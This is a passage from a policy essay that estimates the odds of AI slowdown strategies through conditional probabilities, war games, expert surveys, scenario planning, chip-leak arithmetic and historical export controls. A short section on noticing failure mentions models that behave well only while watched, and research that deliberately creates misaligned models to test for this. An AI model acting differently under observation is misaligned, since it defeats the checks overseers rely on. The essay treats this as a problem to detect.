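Multiplying is correct in both cases, as long as the analyst uses each condition's probability given that the earlier ones have held. The common mistake is to use its overall probability instead. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this with the case of Sally Clark, whom a British court convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons and an appeal court freed in 2003. A pediatrician had told the jury that the chance of two natural deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. That figure came from squaring the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543. But a family's genes or home can make a second death much more likely after a first.

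If each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and the analyst knows nothing about how they are related, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if they always hold or fail together. It is zero if exactly one fails every time, which is possible because five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%. The range is much narrower when the conditions are nearly certain. If each has a 95% chance of holding, the probability that all five hold is between 75% and 95%.

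Meeting one condition sometimes makes another less likely to hold. The government might have to threaten its allies with trade penalties to keep equipment from rivals, and the resulting quarrel could reduce its support at home. Two conditions that each have an 80% chance of holding would both hold 64% of the time if they were independent, but possibly only 60% of the time if they conflicted.

Even a correct combined estimate can be a poor guide to action. In the example, the plan has a 77% chance of meeting all five conditions if resolve is strong and less than a 2% chance if it is weak. A president who hears only "55%" does not learn that the plan's chances depend almost entirely on resolve, which the president can partly control.

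### Splitting a plan into too many steps

The analyst could also break each condition into four steps. Passing the law, for instance, takes a committee, two chambers and the president's signature. If the analyst rates all 20 steps at 80% and treats them as independent, the plan's chance falls from 33% to about 1%, although nothing about the plan has changed. For a condition to be 80% likely, each of its four steps has to be nearly 95% likely once the earlier ones have succeeded.

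Many people hesitate to give probabilities that high. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a sceptic who lists enough stages can therefore "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with Donald Trump's successful first campaign for the Republican nomination. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, figures that might have sounded overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the market.

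*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, which reproduces the argument, gives another reason such estimates come out too low: there may be more than one way to reach a stage. The invented government might have a 60% chance of limiting research through a new law and a 50% chance of doing so by pressuring companies. If the two routes are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one works, but an analyst who considered only the law would estimate 60%.

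One surprising election does not prove that long lists always give estimates that are too low, and some plans really do need many unlikely things to go right. An analyst can check an estimate by judging the whole plan's chance of success directly, then again from a short list of conditions and from a long one. If the answers differ widely, the analyst should look for steps that succeed or fail together, or for routes to success that the lists leave out.

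*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which makes an event look too likely. Someone who lists many separate routes to an event, slightly overestimates each and adds them up will get a very high total. The routes may also overlap. In a survey described by MIT Sloan, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. If each chance were exactly 10%, adding them would give 180%, which is impossible. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 came from a single cause and always occurred together.

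### War games

An analyst can overlook links between conditions. A war game, in which people play officials in an invented crisis, can reveal such links through the players' arguments.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a paper by RAND researchers, describes six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China was starting a $200 billion program to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the second turn, an American company said it had already achieved AGI and asked the government for support. The players had to agree on advice for the president.

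The players' advice depended heavily on two beliefs. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues also found that players wanted the government to be able to judge technical claims quickly, because both turns depended on claims that nobody in the room could check.

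The first belief is much like political resolve in the invented example. It affects whether officials would adopt a national project, how much they would hurry, and whether they would consider a deal. An analyst who rated those conditions separately would miss the connection between them.

The game cannot give the probability that a real president would choose either course. Girven, a member of the RAND team, described the goal of the games as "not prediction but preparedness" when RAND had run 52 of them across nine scenarios. Each game lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, who discuss courses of action that the designers have prepared. Because everyone in a run hears the same discussion, six runs are closer to six observations than to dozens. If 30% of such groups would choose differently from the rest, six groups in a row would still make the majority's choice about 12% of the time.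 In a companion report on a game about rogue AI agents, also titled *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say that judging the best policies will require many more runs of each scenario.

The designers' assumptions can also determine what happens in a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of another game, Intelligence Rising, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Players could learn how they would react to that danger, but the link between chip exports and invasion came from the game.

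Language models could play thousands of games, which would address the problem of small numbers but could make the answer more precise without making it more accurate. When a model both plays the actors and judges the results, its wording determines what each side attempts and what then happens, so every run could repeat the same bias. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use such games to inform policy without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check.

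### Structured expert surveys

Surveys can supply the probabilities that games cannot. In a Delphi survey, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own over several rounds. This limits the influence of the loudest or most senior expert.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of policy over three rounds. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most policies.

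This forecast counts against regulated private development, which needs mandatory rules, but the experts made it in January and February 2025. Since then, the Commerce Department has forced a frontier model off the market, members of Congress have put forward three serious bills, and an election has changed who controls Congress. None of this amounts to a comprehensive law, so the forecast may still prove right. A government should repeat the survey before using the results now.

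The growing scepticism is hard to interpret. Experts may have learned from each other's reasons or just moved toward the majority. A panel can agree closely and still be wrong, especially if its members have read the same papers.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Slow adoption may explain some of that 69-year gap, but the review also reports that different framings of the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

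They recommend asking conditional questions, because officials who know only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether a policy would change that chance. The survey that MIT Sloan describes did this by asking experts to rate every risk twice, once with current policies and once with cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. In the invented example, the analyst should ask how likely the regulator is to hire inspectors in time *if the law passes*. Experts who saw that government resolve makes both steps more likely would say 87% instead of 80%, and the analyst could then safely multiply their answers.

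### Planning for several futures

If a government has to choose a policy before anyone can supply good probabilities, it can describe several different futures and look for policies that work in most of them. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, did this in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026).

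They ask three questions. Will AI progress to superintelligence, or will it level off and remain uneven? Will rivals find it hard or easy to copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to the frontier, or mainly putting existing AI to use? Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
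| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Reach the frontier first, possibly through a national project, while managing shared dangers with China |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Use the lead responsibly, with room to slow down for safety |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Stay at the frontier while strengthening defenses against AI attacks |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defenses |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep innovating and spread AI through industry and the armed forces |
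| 6 | No | Hard | No | Turn a comfortable lead into safe and widely shared benefits |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American AI abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete on deployment, as with 5G phone networks |

Officials start with the world they think most likely, then test each policy against the other worlds. They ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if their main assumption proved wrong. Sullivan and Feldman conclude that computing power, energy, scientific talent, risk management and alliances are valuable in most of the eight worlds.

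Other policies depend much more on which world we are in. In World 1, export controls should be as tight as the government can enforce, but in World 7 they bring less benefit and might even hinder the spread of American AI. In World 3, where catching up is easy, chip controls are nearly useless if China has good chips of its own, but they can still delay it if it is catching up through distillation or theft. A government can most comfortably slow down alone in World 2, where no rival is close.

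The eight worlds are not equally likely, and multiplying separate probabilities for the three questions would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. If each question were an even bet and the answers were independent, every world would have a 12.5% chance. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the US reached superintelligence. If China races 80% of the time in worlds with superintelligence and 20% of the time in the others, World 2 falls to 5% and World 1 rises to 20%. A government that plans to slow down alone should therefore not count on China staying out of the race.

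The essay leaves out whether anyone could control a superintelligence, the question that matters most to advocates of a halt. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding this question if superintelligence comes within reach, but a government that waited until then would have little time to change its plans. The essay also defines success partly as keeping an American advantage over China, so other governments would need to ask different questions. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

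A government that plans for several futures also has to decide which signs to watch for to judge which one it is in. In the invented slowdown, the first sign is the vote on the law. If the law passes, the chance that all five conditions hold rises from 55% to 68%, and if the regulator then hires its inspectors on time, the chance rises to 79%. The government could start training inspectors before the vote and wait until they are in place before ordering companies to stop a training run.

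## Judging partial success and partial failure

The hypothetical one-year slowdown has a 55% chance of meeting all five of its conditions, and it could still achieve something if it misses one or more. On the same assumptions, there is an 18% chance that exactly one condition fails, and the result then depends on which one. If political support ends after eight months, the country still gains eight months. If one leading company ignores the rule, frontier AI may advance as fast as it would have without the rule.

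### Four ways to half succeed

A strategy may cover only some developers. For example, a rule might bind only the five with the most compute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose what people see on social media used much of the rest. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the rule stopped the five completely, developers of open models would catch up in about four months, provided they kept up their pace.

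A strategy may slow development without stopping it, as chip controls have probably done in China, but the delay does little good unless someone uses the extra time.

A strategy may also work for a while and then lapse. Its lasting effect depends on what keeps growing in the meantime. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose a halt stops research for two years while factories keep adding chips at that rate. By the square-root rule, research resumes at 2.6 times its old speed. Without the halt, total progress after *t* years would be proportional to

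√(2.6ᵗ) − 1.

The halt removes the first two years of this progress, which are the slowest. A system that was three years away when the halt began therefore arrives after about three years and eight months, a delay of only eight months. If the halt had also frozen the stock of chips, the delay would have been the full two years. In practice, the delay would probably be longer than eight months, because investors would order fewer chips if nobody could train new models on them.

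Finally, a government may adopt a strategy only after someone has built the model it was meant to prevent. Barnett suggests that governments could then monitor inference for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. If the developer has shared the weights with just a few partners, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. Rules adopted this late can also cover the model's successors.

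### Goals that need nearly complete control

The value of partial control depends on the goal. Suppose 20 developers could build a dangerous model, and each one that escapes control has a 20% chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others.

| Developers under control | Expected number of developers who build a dangerous model | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1% |
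| 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 15 | 1 | 33% |
| 19 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% |

Controlling half the developers gives a government half the possible benefit if it wants fewer dangerous models, but only about a tenth if it wants none at all. In the second case, controlling the last developer adds 20 percentage points, about as much as controlling the first 13 developers.

Every bit of control helps a government buy time. It also helps reduce fraud and ordinary hacking, since each criminal without a capable model is one fewer to deal with. Preventing an engineered pandemic requires nearly complete control, because one group with the right model could be enough to cause one. Preventing any catastrophically dangerous model, in Barnett's broad sense, requires it too, because one such model could help build others. A national project seeking worldwide control and a strategy of deterrence by sabotage also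 need nearly complete success. A single nuclear-armed state could deny the project worldwide control, and deterrence fails if rivals miss one project.

These goals are less demanding if control only has to last until a deadline. If the 20% chance recurs every year, one uncontrolled developer takes five years on average to build a dangerous model, and two take a little under three years to produce the first. A regime that misses one or two developers would fail to prevent dangerous models permanently, but it could still give a government time to strengthen its defenses against disease.

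### What 1% of the world's chips could do

Suppose the world has 20 million top-end AI chips and governments lose track of 1% of them, or 200,000. In training, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak speed at the usual precision. A training run of *C* operations on *n* chips, each doing *r* useful operations a second, takes

*T* = *C*/(*nr*) seconds.

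At 8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, would take about 14 days. xAI's training of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI has estimated, took about five times as many operations, but companies have disclosed little about later runs.

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s, of which Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were already running. If the stock has since grown 2.6-fold a year, it is now about 50 million. One percent of that is 500,000 chips, which could finish the run in just under six days. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the stock estimate has the same margin, the run would take between four and nine days.

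To keep the training run from finishing within a year, governments would have to let fewer than about 8,000 chips escape their control, or 0.016% of the current stock. Monitoring just the biggest owners would miss millions of chips, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned only 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

More than 1% of chips may already have leaked. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025 equals about 3% of all chips sold by then. The US government does not know where most of the smuggled chips are. The Chinese government may know, or could find out, so a halt that China joined in good faith might still bring many of them under control.

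The calculation understates the difficulty of a secret training run, mainly because it assumes that someone can gather the chips in one place. A site with 200,000 H100-equivalents would have matched the largest AI data center in the world in February 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's figures for a larger site, scaled down, imply that it would cost around $10 billion and draw about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American homes use. Power companies and people studying satellite images would probably notice it.

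Untracked chips are also likely to have many owners. If the largest owner has a tenth of the 200,000, its run would take about 145 days. The owners could link their sites over the internet, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this. If linking halved the chips' useful speed, a run on all 200,000 would take 29 days. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for unusual data traffic, though a skilled adversary might disguise the traffic.

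Several other things would slow a secret project. A mixture of older chips with slow memory and poor connections would perform worse than its rating in H100-equivalents suggests. The project would also need good data, skilled staff, and compute for experiments and failed runs.

Better algorithms would make it easier to keep a project secret if it only has to reach a fixed level of danger. At the rates Barnett cites, the model that takes 14 days to train this year would take about five days next year at the slow rate and six hours at the fast one. A project that has to match the best models would get harder to keep secret, because it would need more and more hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide.

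The leak does much less damage if the goal is to slow development. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret project with 200,000 would have 12% as much computing power, and by the square-root rule its research would be about a third as fast as OpenAI's. Governments that wanted a delay would get one, even though the leak could keep them from preventing every dangerous model.

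### Whether a failed moratorium is worse than none

The analysts who compared strategies in December 2024 argued that a failed moratorium could be much worse than never attempting one. They worry that it might slow all developers a little and the most advanced and careful ones a lot. Careful developers would then lose the head start they could have used to build defenses, such as better cybersecurity, before reckless developers caught up. The US would also lose some of its lead, and with it the chance to fall back on a national project. A moratorium could also make itself harder to enforce by delaying advanced AI that might help inspectors detect cheating.

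The usual reply is that even a short delay is valuable. No matter who is ahead at the end, researchers learn more about alignment, companies fix security holes, and governments hire inspectors. A failed attempt can also leave useful records of where the chips are.

The two arguments can be compared with some invented numbers. Say a careful developer that builds superintelligence first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one has a 30% chance. Without a moratorium, the careful developer finishes first 80% of the time, so the overall risk is

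0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If a leaky moratorium cuts the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 80% to 40%, the risk rises from 14% to 22%. The delay would have to make both developers about 36% safer to offset that increase. If the moratorium slowed both equally, the careful developer's chance of finishing first would stay at 80%, and any improvement in safety would lower the risk.

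The 2024 argument is therefore strong against a pause that only conscientious companies observe. It is much weaker against a law that covers every developer in the leading country and ends before foreign rivals catch up, because such a law would not change who finishes first. Between these cases, the argument's strength depends on how well people use the delay, which is hard to know in advance.

Negotiators can reduce the danger to states that show restraint by writing a treaty that takes effect only after enough others have joined, and whose limits loosen if an important state stays out. The London naval treaty of 1936 limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the limit. Japan refused, and the limit rose. The clause protected the states that had shown restraint, but it did not stop the arms race.

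### Three older controls

Governments have tried to contain dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

| Control | What it delayed | What it missed | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear nonproliferation (main treaty in force since 1970) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | Bombs in India, Pakistan and North Korea, and a secret Iraqi program | By the number of nuclear states, compared with either zero new ones or earlier forecasts |
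| Western controls on sales to the Soviet bloc (1949 to 1994) | Soviet progress in computers and electronics | Espionage, copied designs and illegal sales by Western companies | By how many years the Soviet Union lagged in military technology |
| US controls on exporting encryption (mostly lifted in 2000) | Strong encryption in ordinary software sold abroad | Free programs and foreign products | By whether intelligence agencies could still read messages, which was mostly secret, and by what foreigners could already get |

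Nonproliferation looks like a failure or a success depending on what it is compared with. Several states have built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine do today. The treaty only partly explains this, since American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and the expense deterred others.

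Iraq's nuclear program shows how data center inspections could fail. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked secretly elsewhere, sometimes in other buildings at the same complex. Inspectors discovered the scale of the program only after Iraq lost the war. A new model agreement in 1997 gave them wider access, including to undeclared sites. Inspectors verifying a halt on AI would need similar access from the beginning.

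Western allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee, CoCom, which kept a common list of goods that members would not freely sell. Soviet engineers got around the controls on computers partly by copying IBM's designs, which gave them working machines but kept them several years behind. It is hard to say how much of the lag was due to the controls, because central planning also held back Soviet industry. In the early 1980s, a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, illegally supplied the Soviet Union with advanced milling equipment, which American officials said helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers. The West may have lost an important military advantage through the sale of a few machines, even though Soviet industry as a whole stayed behind.

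Encryption controls did worst. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its encryption was weak, typically with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by such a key in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers. By then PGP, a strong encryption program that American programmer Phil Zimmermann released for free in 1991, had spread around the world. The controls mostly affected ordinary users, who accepted whatever came with their software, while criminals and foreign governments could download stronger encryption. They also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old weak keys.

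Chips resemble the equipment for making nuclear fuel because they are physical, expensive and hard to manufacture. History suggests that controls on chips can delay a rival for years but will leak. Published weights and training methods are more like the encryption program PGP, and a government should expect little from controls on them after publication. The nuclear comparison also makes chip controls look more effective than they are, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

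### Noticing failure in time

Suppose officials have agreed to end a slowdown when tests show a lead of less than three months. Test results are noisy, so some alarms will be false. If each monthly test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 72%. Waiting for two alarms in a row cuts that to about 10%, but delays the response by a month. That delay is acceptable with a three-month lead, but perhaps not if someone has stolen the weights, so officials should act on the first good evidence of theft.

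Problems with alignment are harder to spot because a capable model may behave well only while watched. Barnett and Scher suggest several sources of evidence, including tests that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave unobserved and experiments that deliberately create misaligned models for study. They also suggest learning from easier problems, since developers who can't stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules will probably also struggle to give it more complicated safety properties. Such failures are good evidence of trouble, but their absence would be much weaker evidence of safety.

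### Which strategies can change course

Regulated private development leaves the most options open, because inspectors, tests and reporting rules are useful under almost any other strategy. Pacing is also easy to change. A government can lift the cap if it loses its lead, or tighten it toward a halt if a rival agrees to stop too.

Governments can move from a halt to carefully regulated development if they release compute gradually enough to avoid a sudden jump. Switching from a halt to a national project would be much harder, because a state would have to break its agreement in front of the inspectors it had admitted. Deterrence by sabotage could lead to a verified agreement if both sides tired of the standoff, but an attack that killed people could make talks impossible.

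A national project is the hardest to leave. The government can order its own researchers to stop, and Barnett and Scher point out that a halt would be simpler with only a few projects. But rivals that started their own projects in response would have no reason to believe an announcement that the American one had ended, and the US could not prove that it had deleted its most advanced models. The US would also have to quickly build a verification system with countries it had just been trying to dominate.

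The people in charge may not want to stop either. Barnett and Scher note that a change of course might require leaders to give up power, and ask who should have the authority to order it. Those leaders would also control most of the evidence that the project was too dangerous. Racing makes that evidence harder to find, because researchers in a hurry notice and solve only the easier problems.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original reason had disappeared. American and British leaders had started work on the bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, but hardly anyone else did, and work continued on a bomb for use against Japan.

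A government that starts a national project anyway should decide at the beginning what evidence would lead it to stop, and give people outside the project the power to judge that evidence. It should also keep talking to rivals about verification, even if neither side expects to need it soon.

The table below gives a fallback for each condition. The signs are examples, and a government would have to set its own thresholds.

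| Failed condition | Early sign | Remaining benefit | Next option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action before the point of no return | A company's internal model can do most of its AI research without people | Rules can still cover successors and large clusters | Monitor inference at the developer and strengthen outside defenses |
| A lead over rivals | Two monthly tests in a row show a gap of less than three months | Safety research and security fixes already finished | Match the rival's speed and offer a joint limit |
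| Secure weights | Large unexplained data transfers, or a rival's model that behaves like an unreleased one | The thief may lack the compute to run many copies or train a successor | Secure the next model before training it, and shorten any slowdown |
| Legal power over companies | A judge suspends an order, or a company openly refuses one | Voluntary agreements and information already collected | Pass a statute, and use narrower orders until then |
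| Implementation capacity | Unfilled posts, missed deadlines, and officials who rely on companies' own counts | Rules that are easy to check, such as limits on very large clusters | Simplify the rule and use outside auditors, with government checks |
| Rivals' cooperation | A rival refuses inspectors or builds large sites it has not declared | Domestic safety rules and channels for reporting incidents | Pace alone while the lead lasts, and keep negotiating |
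| Verification | Chip sales exceed declared stocks by more than one training run would need | Delay for projects too large to hide | Aim for delay instead of prevention, and search for the missing chips |
| Enough progress on alignment | New models keep getting around safety measures, and researchers cannot explain why | Better knowledge of which methods fail | Extend the slowdown or move toward a halt |
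| Lasting political support | Legislators add exemptions or cut the agency's budget | Trained staff, chip records and any law still in force | Keep a milder rule that protects the monitoring system |
| Protection against abuse of power | Leaders dismiss overseers or use inspection data against critics | Very little if the same people control the most advanced AI | Suspend the powers through courts or Congress, and divide control among several organisations |
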